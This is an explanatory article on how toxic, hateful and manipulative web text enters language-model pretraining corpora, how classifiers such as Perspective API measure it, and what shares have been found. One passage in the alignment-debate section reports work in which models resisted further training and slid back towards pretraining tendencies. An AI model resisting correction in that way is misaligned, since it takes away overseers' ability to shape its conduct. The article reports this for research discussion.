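# Toxic, manipulative and antisocial text in web training data

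## How web text becomes training data, and why its bad parts matter

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn most of what they know from text on the public web. That text includes encyclopedia articles, repair guides and letters of condolence, but also racial abuse, phishing messages (which trick people into giving up passwords or money) and tutorials on wearing down another person's will. Developers filter out some of this harmful material before training, but much of it remains. Researchers disagree about how the remaining material affects a model. The answer bears on whether models learn human values easily because people write so much about those values.

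### Prediction, base models and post-training

A language model handles text as tokens, each usually a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. The training procedure then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that did come next. In symbols, the procedure minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over every position t in the training text, or corpus. No term in that sum depends on whether a sentence is kind, true or legal, so a slur on a hate forum counts for as much as the right answer in a chemistry textbook.

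Predicting the next token is a broad skill because almost any task can be written as a text to continue. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an English sentence followed by "translated to French is", which a good predictor completes with a translation.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text it is given in the same manner, so it tends to continue a rant with more ranting. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations and feedback on its answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) notes that pretraining typically takes most of the computing power and supplies most of the data.

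### One page's route into a corpus

Before a model can train on a long message posted to a small discussion forum, a crawler (a program that visits web pages and saves copies) must find the page. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, but that is expensive, and many corpora instead start from Common Crawl, a public collection of website snapshots that has grown since 2007. FineWeb, a corpus that the company Hugging Face released in 2024, draws on 96 of those snapshots. Penedo and colleagues documented each step between the crawl and the finished corpus.

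Software first strips the page down to its main text, removing menus and other boilerplate. It then checks the page's address against a blocklist of adult sites. The blocklist for the OSCAR corpus has roughly 3.7 million records and is usually used to control internet access in schools, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes another corpus, RefinedWeb, which was filtered by blocking 4.6 million domains and scoring each address by the words in it.

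If the forum page gets past the blocklist, a classifier estimates whether its text is English, and FineWeb keeps only pages that score at least 0.65. Rules from an earlier corpus then remove repetitive or otherwise low-quality pages. About 36 trillion tokens remain at this point.

The web contains many copies of the same text, so the next step removes near-duplicates. The software cuts each document into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in any one group. For two documents that share a fraction s of their sequences, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is about 77% when s is 0.75 and about 5% when s is 0.5. The software keeps one document from each cluster of duplicates, which shrinks the corpus to 20 trillion tokens.

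Deduplication can greatly change the mix of good and bad text, even though it seems unrelated to quality. Penedo and colleagues first tried removing duplicates across all the snapshots at once. One snapshot from 2013 lost about 90% of its text, and what remained was worse than what was removed, with more advertisements and more incoherent lists of keywords. They then deduplicated each snapshot separately instead.

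The last filters check the layout of the text. They remove a document if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together with some rules borrowed from an older corpus called C4, these filters reduce FineWeb to 15 trillion tokens.

After the blocklist of adult sites, the remaining tests select for good prose, regardless of what it means. Plenty of harmful text is good prose. A swindler's fluent, well-punctuated letter would pass all of these tests, while a harmless page of one-line birthday greetings might well fail.

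### Word lists, classifiers and upvotes

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a filtered version of the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. One filter dropped every document that contained even one entry from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed the corpus with and without that filter. The English part of the snapshot held 1.1 billion documents. The other filters cut this to 395 million, and the word list cut it further to 365 million.

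That last step removed under 8% of the documents but about 21% of the tokens, reducing the total from 198 billion to 156 billion. The discarded documents were therefore much longer than average, as one would expect when a single listed word is enough to remove a document, since longer texts have more chances to contain one. Dodge and colleagues found that the rule disproportionately removed text in African American English and text that discussed LGBTQ+ identities.

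More recent corpora rely on classifiers that grade whole documents. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) began with a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, applied RefinedWeb's rules, removed duplicates and kept the documents that a quality classifier rated highly. The result, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the pool. Penedo and colleagues filtered FineWeb in a similar way. They had a language model score 460,000 pages for educational value, trained a small classifier on most of those scores and kept 1.3 trillion tokens as FineWeb-Edu.

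These quality filters can reduce the amount of hateful text even though they don't target it. A model trained on plain FineWeb predicted text from 4chan, Gab (a social network popular with the far right) and misogynist "manosphere" forums better than a model trained on FineWeb-Edu. It also better predicted Twitter posts in African American English, so the educational filter had a side effect similar to the one Dodge and colleagues found in C4. Some developers screen for toxicity directly. For example, the developers of the Dolma corpus used both rules and classifiers.

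OpenAI used Reddit, a site where users post links and vote on them, to choose pages for WebText, the corpus behind GPT-2. It collected pages linked in posts with at least three karma, the site's measure of approval. OpenWebText, an open-source replica, uses the same rule and keeps only English pages longer than 128 tokens, about 8 million documents in all. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) found that the two corpora overlap by only about 29%, so a measurement of one may not hold for the other.

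Karma measures what readers liked, which for some readers includes abuse. OpenAI excluded a list of sexually explicit and offensive Reddit communities, but Gehman and colleagues still traced at least 40,000 of GPT-2's training documents to The_Donald, to which Reddit had restricted access, and 4,000 to WhiteRights, which Reddit had banned. The votes also affected GPT-3's training data, because OpenAI used WebText, GPT-2's training set, among its examples of good writing when it trained the classifier that filtered Common Crawl for GPT-3.

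All of this concerns corpora that outsiders can inspect. Li and colleagues point out that the developers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma let anyone download the models but have not published the training sets. A count of harmful text in an open corpus is at best a proxy for the amount in the training data of the best-known commercial models.

### The argument from dense text

The dispute over values began with a worry about what happens as AI systems become more capable. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that a system's skills will carry over to situations far from its training better than its good behaviour will. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope were far more hopeful in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", and put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. Steven Byrnes reports that figure and disagrees with it in *Thoughts on "AI is easy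 to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, turned Soares's claim around. Most of his post argues that judging is easier than acting. Checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and young children know what they want well before they can get it. The models that score answers during post-training are often small additions to a much larger system. One strand of the post concerns text, though. Values come mostly "for free" from pretraining, Millidge argues, because the data on them is ample: "humans love to discuss values!" Set out in steps, that strand runs:

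1. Models readily learn what text displays densely.
2. Human text displays care, honesty and fairness densely.
3. So models learn human values readily.

Millidge observes that language models are not obviously worse than people at judging whether situations are ethical. This is good evidence that models learn values if learning a value means understanding it, but much weaker evidence if it means acting on it.

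Published replies focus on this gap between knowing what people want and being motivated by it. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, a response to Belrose and Pope, grants that an AI will easily predict what people want, but expects the AI's own motives to match those wants only within the narrow conditions of training. It compares this with human evolution. People understood how reproduction works but still invented birth control, because they cared about things other than spreading their genes. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* likewise denies that the main obstacle is an AI misunderstanding what its supervisors want. It argues that training favours simple solutions, which makes competence likely to generalise but does much less for good conduct. Millidge concedes part of the point, writing that he does not completely understand how developers would instil values in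 some kinds of system, as opposed to having the system represent them.

A separate objection starts from the first premise. If models readily learn whatever human text contains in abundance, they also readily learn cruelty, fraud and manipulation, which are abundant in it too. The conclusion in step 3 still holds, but it is much less reassuring, because abundance alone no longer explains why a model would act on the honest part of what it has learned and not on the rest.

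Gehman and colleagues had found some evidence for the objection before the dispute took this form. They had five models generate text from only a start-of-text marker, and scored the results with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. Each model could be expected to produce at least one passage scoring above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, within 100 attempts. GPT-1, which had trained on a highly toxic corpus of books, did worst. A model set to write in the style of Wikipedia did much better. Gehman and colleagues concluded that models probably acquire toxicity from their pretraining data.

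### Four replies for the evidence to test

Researchers can measure the harmful share of web text, but a percentage alone may mislead. One percent of FineWeb would be 150 billion tokens, roughly the size of all of C4. A defender of the original argument can say that the harmful share is small, but the premise is about what text displays "densely", which could mean a large share of the corpus or simply enough examples to learn from. If a model needs only a certain number of scam letters to learn the pattern, a tiny share of an enormous corpus will be enough.

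Much text about harm also condemns it. A court report on a swindler teaches a model how the swindle worked and, often in the same paragraph, that people despise it. How much this helps depends on how much of the text condemns harm and how much promotes it. A word list like C4's cannot measure that, because it treats a slur and an essay about the slur the same way. Condemnation helps less with deception, because a phishing letter is written to pass for honest correspondence and so contains no condemnation of phishing.

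Another reply is that producing harmful text on cue differs from having a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations without being asked to. A base model that writes a convincing threat for a thriller has predicted the genre correctly. The unprompted results also fit this reading fairly well. GPT-2 had a 33% chance of producing at least one toxic passage in 25 attempts, which implies a rate of about 1.6% per passage if the attempts are independent. The same classifier rated 4.3% of documents in WebText, its training corpus, as toxic. The comparison is loose because the passages ran to at most 20 tokens and the documents were far longer. Still, a model that imitated the web accurately would produce some abuse without any special tendency towards it. The same reasoning applies to kindness, so a corpus full of kind writing may only teach a model to write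 kindly on cue, without giving it a kind disposition.

The remaining reply is that the base model learns the whole range of human conduct, and developers then select the part they want in post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* challenges this reply's assumption that pretraining leaves fairly neutral material for later stages to shape. It cites work in which models resisted further training and slid back towards tendencies from pretraining. Selection partly worked when Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on non-toxic documents. The chance of at least one toxic passage among 25 fell from 33% to 9% when the model wrote unprompted, but only from 88% to 59% when it was given a toxic prompt. GPT-2 was a small model and this treatment was much simpler than what an assistant now receives, so the result is weak evidence about how much modern post-training can change.

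## What counts as toxic, manipulative or antisocial text

How much harmful text a corpus contains depends on what counts as harmful. Almost any definition of toxicity covers a forum post that calls a stranger an idiot, but the definition researchers have used most does not cover a polite letter that persuades a pensioner to hand over her savings.

Toxic text insults, threatens or degrades people, or promotes harm. Hate speech is toxic text that attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a race or a religion, so calling someone an idiot is toxic but not hateful. Manipulative text tries to influence readers by deceiving or exploiting them, as a phishing letter does, or teaches others how to do so. Advertisements and heated editorials also try to influence readers, but they are manipulative only if they deceive or exploit them. Antisocial text is the general term for toxic and manipulative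 text. Topical text, such as court reports, scholarship and advice to victims of fraud, is about a harm but does not promote it.

### Perspective API and its score

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run Perspective API since 2017 as a free service for moderating online comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxic language as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably drive someone out of the conversation. The service scores toxicity from 0 to 1, and Gehman and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5. It also gives separate scores for attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack.

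This definition suits comment sections, where the worry is that abuse drives people away. It fits fraud badly, because a swindler wants the reader to stay. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) doubt that even abuse drives people away, citing an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. They also point out that Jigsaw's training data doesn't match its definition. Under the definition, a toxic comment must be both rude and likely to drive people away, but Jigsaw's instructions let annotators label a comment toxic on either ground alone.

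The chance that a text with a given score is toxic depends on how common toxic texts are in the collection. Gehman and colleagues treated the score itself as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated it, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw calibrated it on a dataset that was half toxic. In such a dataset, a score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3 that a text is toxic. In a collection where only 4% of texts are toxic, the same score gives odds of (7 × 4) to (3 × 96), or about a 9% chance.

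Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, found a similar gap in practice. They asked five trained annotators to judge 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the UK's 2017 election, with equal numbers from every part of the score range. A tweet that scored 0.7 had roughly a 20% chance of being toxic. Half of the tweets scored above 0.5, but the annotator who found the most toxicity marked only 103 of the 1,000. For every annotator, then, most of the tweets flagged at a threshold of 0.5 would have been ones they did not consider toxic. Another annotator marked just 12 tweets, so even the "true" amount of toxic text depends on who is judging.

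Jigsaw built the tool for short comments. Hartmann and colleagues report that it scores only the first 501 characters of a text, so anyone scoring a whole web page has to split it into pieces. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) shows that rescoring old text with a newer version changed the toxicity ranking of models on HELM, a widely used set of tests. About 10,000 of Gehman and colleagues' 100,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Two toxicity counts made a few years apart may therefore differ only because the tool changed.

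### Safe, topical and toxic pages

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheme for classifying whole web pages by five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as disinformation), sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. For each kind, a page is safe if it has nothing to do with the harm, topical if it discusses the harm without promoting it, and toxic if it promotes the harm. Under illegal activities, an IBM page on ethical hacking is topical, while a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic. Under ideological harm, a BBC page on why some people believe the Earth is flat is topical.

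A page can be toxic under this scheme without containing a rude word. The scheme covers some manipulative text, since it counts guides to financial fraud as toxic. But manipulation is not one of its five harms, so a guide to wearing down a partner's resistance by legal means doesn't clearly fit any of them.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used grades instead of classes. They had a language model score FineWeb pages for safety risk from 0 to 5, and treated pages scoring 4 or 5 as significantly harmful. Grades allow for degrees of harm, but a sober page on a serious subject may get the same score as a mildly nasty page on a trivial one.

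### Hard cases

A news report that quotes a slur repeats the word without insulting anyone. Philosophers call this mentioning a word rather than using it. The report counts as topical under Mendu and colleagues' scheme. Few readers would leave a discussion because of it, so it shouldn't be toxic under Jigsaw's definition either. The same is true of a suicide-prevention page that describes suicidal thoughts.

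Classifiers confuse mentioning hateful language with using it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested them on counterspeech, which challenges hateful claims and often repeats them. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of these replies as hateful, and GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 9%. Much of GPT-4's error came from failing to recognise mentions. Across hate speech and misinformation, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had failed to recognise as mentions, compared with 4.5% of those it had recognised. Quotation marks would help, but people often leave them out in informal writing.

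Some pages record an atrocity without comment. Maini and colleagues cite a page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a short factual caption. Mendu and colleagues' scheme would class such neutral documentation as topical and keep it. Maini and colleagues instead had a language model rewrite the page as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child the racism behind the killings.

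An essay that presents one race as inferior in calm, scholarly prose is toxic under Mendu and colleagues' scheme because it promotes racial hatred. It arguably meets Jigsaw's definition too, since most people would find it disrespectful. But Perspective could easily give it a low score. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) wrote 250 short texts to expose the tool's weaknesses. A claim that boys are better at maths than girls scored about 0.25, and a sentence barring people of the reader's race from a forum scored 0.36.

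A courteous fraud letter would probably score lower still. An offer to keep someone's secret "as long as you do what I tell you" scored 0.12, below a harmless remark about long hair (0.17). The definition misses fraud letters too. Mendu and colleagues' published examples of toxic text include guides to fraud but not fraudulent letters, which contain no instructions. A reader who judges text by harmful intent would count them as toxic.

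Piedras and colleagues kept many of their examples only because Perspective had scored them below 0.5, so their test is good evidence of the kinds of text Perspective can miss, but not of how often it misses them. They also included 18 harmless sentences with swear words, such as exclamations of delight, and Perspective flagged all 18.

This reliance on individual words is bad for people who use slurs in a friendly way within the group the slurs once targeted. Such reclaimed slang isn't toxic on either definition, but Hartmann and colleagues cite several studies in which Perspective disproportionately flagged both it and African American English. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" got a toxic score. Perspective also missed much of the implicit hate directed at minorities. Jigsaw never documented who had annotated its training comments, so outsiders can measure these biases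 but cannot trace their causes. A filter that uses the score has the same biases and removes more of some people's writing than of others'.

A villain's threats in a novel are harder to classify. The author isn't threatening anyone, but Perspective scores a passage without its context, so the same words get the same score in a thriller as in a stalker's email. Mendu and colleagues' scheme classifies the whole page, which helps if the page includes the rest of the story. If it contains only the villain's speech, even a careful human reader may be unable to tell whether the threats are fictional.

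### How accurate the classifiers are

Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgments of 100 documents from OpenWebText and found 88% agreement. On text written by GPT-2, agreement was 80%. High agreement is easy to achieve when toxic text is rare. If 4% of documents are toxic, a classifier that never flags anything is right 96% of the time. The correlation between Perspective's scores and the human judgments, 0.83 on the OpenWebText documents, is therefore better evidence that the tool detected toxicity to some degree.

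Precision and recall are more informative than agreement. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly harmful, and recall is the share of truly harmful texts that the classifier flags. Mendu and colleagues measured both on 491 web pages. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a deliberately broad prompt to pick out, from a million random Common Crawl pages, about 50,000 that might involve one of their five harms. They then sampled from these pages across many topics, added some unrelated pages, and had two in-house experts label them all.

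Jigsaw's Perspective tool identified toxic pages with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51, so it missed about half of them. To help it perform well, Mendu and colleagues split pages into 500-character pieces, took the highest score and chose the best threshold, 0.4. The tool missed some pages because Jigsaw had not trained it to recognise drug markets or extreme diets.

Mendu and colleagues' own classifier, TTP (Topical and Toxic Prompt), is a set of detailed instructions and examples for GPT-4o. Its precision was 0.87 and its recall 0.79, but these figures may somewhat overstate its performance because the researchers refined the prompt to improve its results on this evaluation set. TTP also depends heavily on the model that runs it. With the same instructions, recall was only 0.55 for Google's Gemini 2 Flash and 0.23 for its smaller Gemma 2.

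Mendu and colleagues then trained HarmFormer, a much smaller and cheaper model, on 253,000 pages that TTP had labelled. They tested it on other pages labelled by TTP, so the results measure how closely its labels match TTP's rather than those people would give.

| Kind of harm | Toxic pages among the 491 | TTP precision | TTP recall | HarmFormer precision | HarmFormer recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
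| Hate and violence | 43 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Ideological harm | 50 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Sexual content | 41 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 21 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 12 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Toxic in any way | up to 167 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Hate and violence was the hardest category for HarmFormer, and it tied with ideological harm as the hardest for TTP when precision and recall are combined. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to "reporting webpages", which relay a hateful statement or a violent incident without endorsing it. This is another case of the use and mention problem, and such pages are very common. The figures for self-inflicted harm come from only 12 toxic pages. They imply that TTP found ten of those and wrongly flagged about seven others.

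Both test sets contain far more harmful text than the web does. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this difference affects hate speech detection. They drew 240,000 random tweets from a single day in 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and had three annotators label each one. On average, 0.7% were hateful. The classifiers' average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 87% on sentences written to test classifiers, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9% on the random tweets. For English, the average precision of Perspective's identity-attack score was 59% on the academic datasets and 10% on the random tweets.

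Many of the false alarms among the highest-scoring tweets were offensive but not hateful, and others only mentioned hate speech. Offensive tweets would often count as toxic under Jigsaw's broader definition, so these errors would inflate a count of toxic text somewhat less than a count of hate speech.

### What replaces Perspective API

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The service still runs as of October 2026, but Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access in February and won't help users move to another tool. It gives advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool as its reasons. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to score new text on the same scale or recheck an old result. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, which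 researchers can use to compare its successors with it.

None of the alternatives is a straightforward replacement. Detoxify is open source, but it was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI's free moderation service sorts text into 13 fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, which would again produce scores that can't be compared. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, whose weights anyone can download, classify text according to a written policy. They are more flexible, but each user has to supply a definition, and studies that use different policies will count different things.

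Mendu and colleagues compared several of these tools on 1,680 labelled texts from OpenAI. Llama Guard 3 caught more of the toxic texts than Perspective (recall of 0.81 against 0.55) but raised more false alarms (precision of 0.56 against 0.82). TTP did best overall, with a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.72. To handle whole corpora, Mendu and colleagues, like Maini and colleagues, use a large language model to label a sample of pages, then train a small classifier on the labels.

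### From the measured share to the true share

When researchers report how much of a corpus is harmful, they are usually reporting how much of it a classifier flagged. Let p be the true share of harmful pages, r the classifier's recall and f its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless pages that it wrongly flags. The measured share, q, is then

q = r × p + f × (1 − p).

Perspective's recall is 0.51, so in a corpus of 100,000 pages with 4,000 harmful ones, it would flag 2,040 of the harmful pages. If f, the share of harmless pages it wrongly flags, is 0.5%, it would also flag 480 harmless pages. The measured share of harmful pages would then be 2.5% instead of the true 4%, and 81% of the flagged pages would be harmful.

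If only 500 of the 100,000 pages are harmful, the tool flags 255 of them, along with about 498 harmless pages. The measured share is 0.75%, so the tool now overestimates the true share of 0.5%, and precision drops to 34%. With these error rates, missed pages and false alarms cancel out when the true share is about 1%.

The same classifier had lower precision because precision depends on the share of pages that are harmless. About a third of the pages in Mendu and colleagues' test set were toxic. In a corpus where 96% or more of the pages are harmless, even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms for each harmful page found. Researchers can therefore infer little about precision in the corpus from a precision of 0.80 on the test set.

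The false-positive rate doesn't carry over directly either. If no page in the test set had two labels, Perspective's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 21 of 324 non-toxic pages, or 6.6%. But 211 of those pages were topical, the kind of harmless page most likely to cause false alarms. If all 21 mistakes were topical pages, the tool wrongly flags about a tenth of such pages. In a corpus where one page in twenty is topical, that comes to roughly 0.5% of harmless pages, the rate assumed above. This rate is plausible, but nobody has measured it on a random sample of web pages.

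Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true share:

p = (q − f) / (r − f).

The estimated true share depends heavily on the false positive rate, f. With a recall of 0.51, a measured share of 2.5% implies a true share of 4.9% if f is 0, 3% if f is 1%, and 1% if f is 2%. Labelling a few thousand random pages by hand would narrow this range much more than another enriched test set would.

Recall is uncertain too. Apart from the unrelated pages, the test set contained only pages that the broad GPT-4o prompt had flagged, so the measured recall leaves out any harmful pages that the prompt missed. Mendu and colleagues had checked the prompt on about 200 pages found through search engines, and it flagged them all. But pages found by searching for a harmful topic are probably easier to recognise than a well-disguised scam. If classifiers miss more in a real corpus than in the test, the true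 share of harmful pages is higher than the formula gives, and manipulative text is likely to make up much of the difference.

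## How much harmful text has been found in training corpora

Most estimates of the share of toxic pages in English web corpora fall between 2% and about 4%. Estimates for hate speech vary far more, from 0.2% to nearly 18% of pages in Common Crawl alone, depending mainly on the detection tool and the score cutoff.

### Toxic documents in WebText and its replica

Gehman and colleagues ran Perspective API over WebText and its replica, OpenWebText, which hold about 8 million documents each. About 344,000 WebText documents (4.3%) and 168,000 OpenWebText documents (2.1%) counted as toxic at a threshold of 0.5.

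WebText's higher share is surprising, because OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities and, according to Gehman and colleagues, had also blocked "bad" words. The two corpora drew on Reddit links from different but overlapping periods, which may explain part of the gap. The comparison also changes with the attribute that Perspective scores:

| Perspective attribute | OpenWebText | WebText |
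|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Severe toxicity | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Insult | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| Profanity | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| Sexual content | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Threat | 5.5% | 4.2% |
| Identity attack | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Flirtation | 7.9% | 4.3% |

OpenWebText has more threats, identity attacks and flirtation than WebText. WebText's shares are oddly uniform across categories, all between 4.1% and 5.0%. Severe toxicity should be much rarer than ordinary toxicity, as it is in OpenWebText, but the two are almost equally common in WebText. The claim that WebText was twice as toxic as its replica is therefore less certain than the headline figures suggest.

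The threshold also matters a lot, because most flagged documents scored only slightly above it. For a separate experiment, Gehman and colleagues collected about 153,000 of the most toxic documents in OpenWebText, nearly as many as the 168,000 that count as toxic in the whole corpus. The collected documents had an average score of only 0.59. In Vidgen and colleagues' test, a tweet that scored 0.7 had about a 20% chance of being toxic. Web pages differ from tweets, but a human reader would probably find many of the 168,000 documents harmless.

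Document length could have led Gehman and colleagues to underestimate the toxicity of OpenWebText. An average OpenWebText document has nearly 5,000 characters, and Perspective scores only the first 501, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Unless Gehman and colleagues split the documents before scoring them, their result reflects only about the first tenth of an average document and misses any abuse after that.

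"RealToxicityPrompts" suggests that OpenWebText and WebText simply reflect the "natural" rate of toxicity online, citing earlier research that put abusive content on Twitter at between 0.1% and 3%. OpenWebText falls within that range, but WebText, at 4.3%, is above it.

Gehman and colleagues also scored 100,000 random sentences from BooksCorpus, the collection of 7,000 books that OpenAI used to train GPT-1, and 9.1% came out as toxic. This figure is a share of sentences, so it can't be compared with the others. Nearly every book could contain some toxic sentences without any book being toxic as a whole. Both examples they print come from fiction, and in one the insults are a character's, not the author's.

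### Where the toxic documents came from

OpenWebText records the address of each page, so Gehman and colleagues could look up which Reddit communities had shared it. Because WebText has no such records, they could trace only the WebText documents that also appear in OpenWebText, of which there are at least 2.3 million.

Reddit users had shared at least 212,000 OpenWebText documents, about 3% of the corpus, in communities that Reddit had quarantined (hidden from casual visitors) or later banned. At least 63,000 of the documents found in both corpora had also been shared there. Documents from these communities were toxic considerably more often than the rest.

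A link shared in a hateful community doesn't necessarily lead to a hateful page. Almost all of the most common sites in OpenWebText are news sites, and members of a racist forum will readily share an ordinary newspaper report about crime. The figure of 212,000 therefore reflects who shared the pages, which is only loosely related to what they contain. Even a document with a high toxicity score can be ambiguous. One WebText document shared on The_Donald scored 0.84, but it appears to repeat insults against Melania Trump in order to accuse her critics of misogyny.

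Gehman and colleagues also matched documents to outside ratings of news sites' factual reliability. Sites with lower ratings tended to have a higher proportion of toxic documents, though the link was moderate (a rank correlation of −0.35). At least 272,000 of the documents found in both corpora came from sites of low or mixed reliability.

OpenWebText contains more documents from unreliable sites than toxic documents, so at least 104,000 of the documents from unreliable sites must have scored below 0.5 for toxicity. A count of toxic documents leaves out false stories written in polite language.

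### Hate speech and pornography in Common Crawl

Both of those corpora contain pages that Reddit users had already selected. Common Crawl is much closer to the raw web. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) randomly sampled 1% of the files in Common Crawl's snapshot from November and December 2020. Filtering by language left 5,835,339 pages.

DELIMIT, a neural network trained on social media posts, flagged 5.24% of the pages as containing hate speech. HateSonar, a simpler statistical classifier trained on text from Twitter and web forums, flagged 4.02%. A search for hateful words and phrases from a list found at least three matches in 6.38% of the pages.

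These results are similar, but the last one depends on the choice to flag only pages with at least three matches. The word list would have flagged 17.78% of pages if one match were enough, and 1.16% if ten were required. Luccioni and Viviano required three because word lists produce many false alarms.

The tools also flagged different pages as hateful. The word list found racial slurs, while HateSonar also picked up debates about racial supremacy and racially charged conspiracy theories. Many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornographic and mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. So although the three tools flagged similar numbers of pages, their estimates don't confirm one another.

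Luccioni and Viviano used only a word list, drawn from adult websites, to detect sexual content. It flagged 2.36% of pages at a threshold of one match, 1.36% at three and 0.73% at ten.

They then tested whether a common quality filter would remove these pages. The filter uses a language model trained on good text, such as Wikipedia, and measures how badly that model predicts each page. This measure is called perplexity, and a page with low perplexity reads more like Wikipedia. Luccioni and Viviano divided their sample into thirds by perplexity and compared the best third with the worst:

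| Measure | Whole sample | Best third | Worst third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual terms, 3 or more | 1.36% | 0.42% | 3.11% |
| Sexual terms, 10 or more | 0.73% | 0.08% | 1.98% |
| Hateful terms, 3 or more | 6.38% | 6.19% | 8.26% |
| HateSonar | 4.02% | 3.47% | 5.09% |
| DELIMIT | 5.24% | 5.77% | 5.66% |

Keeping only the best third would sharply reduce the share of pornographic pages but leave the share of hateful pages roughly unchanged. By DELIMIT's count, hateful pages were slightly more common in the best third than in the worst. This is probably because a racist essay can look a lot like an encyclopedia article, while a page of pornographic keywords does not.

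Mendu and colleagues later classified a different sample of Common Crawl and found that only 0.2% of pages promote hate or violence, 20 to 30 times lower than the estimates from 2021. Part of the difference comes from their definition, which counts a page such as a news report about a racist attack as topical rather than toxic. But topical pages on hate and violence made up only another 1.2%, for a total of 1.4%, which is still below the 2021 estimates. Their classifier, TTP, also missed some pages. It detected 61% of the toxic pages of this kind in its test, and correcting for that would raise the 0.2% only to about 0.3%.

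The rest are most likely false alarms. DELIMIT and HateSonar were trained on social media, and Tonneau and colleagues found that hate speech detectors perform far worse on random tweets than on the datasets researchers usually test them with. The share of web pages that promote hatred is probably several times lower than 4% to 6%.

### Three million pages from three corpora

The most detailed count covers a million English pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o with the TTP prompt to label every page for five kinds of harm. The figures are percentages of pages.

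| Kind of harm | Toxic, Common Crawl | Toxic, C4 | Toxic, FineWeb | Topical, Common Crawl | Topical, C4 | Topical, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Ideological harm | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Sexual content | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Illegal activities | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
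| Any of the five | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.6 |

The toxic categories add up to more than the totals because one page can promote several kinds of harm. With a million random pages, the sampling error on a share of 4% is only about 0.04 percentage points either way, so labelling errors matter far more.

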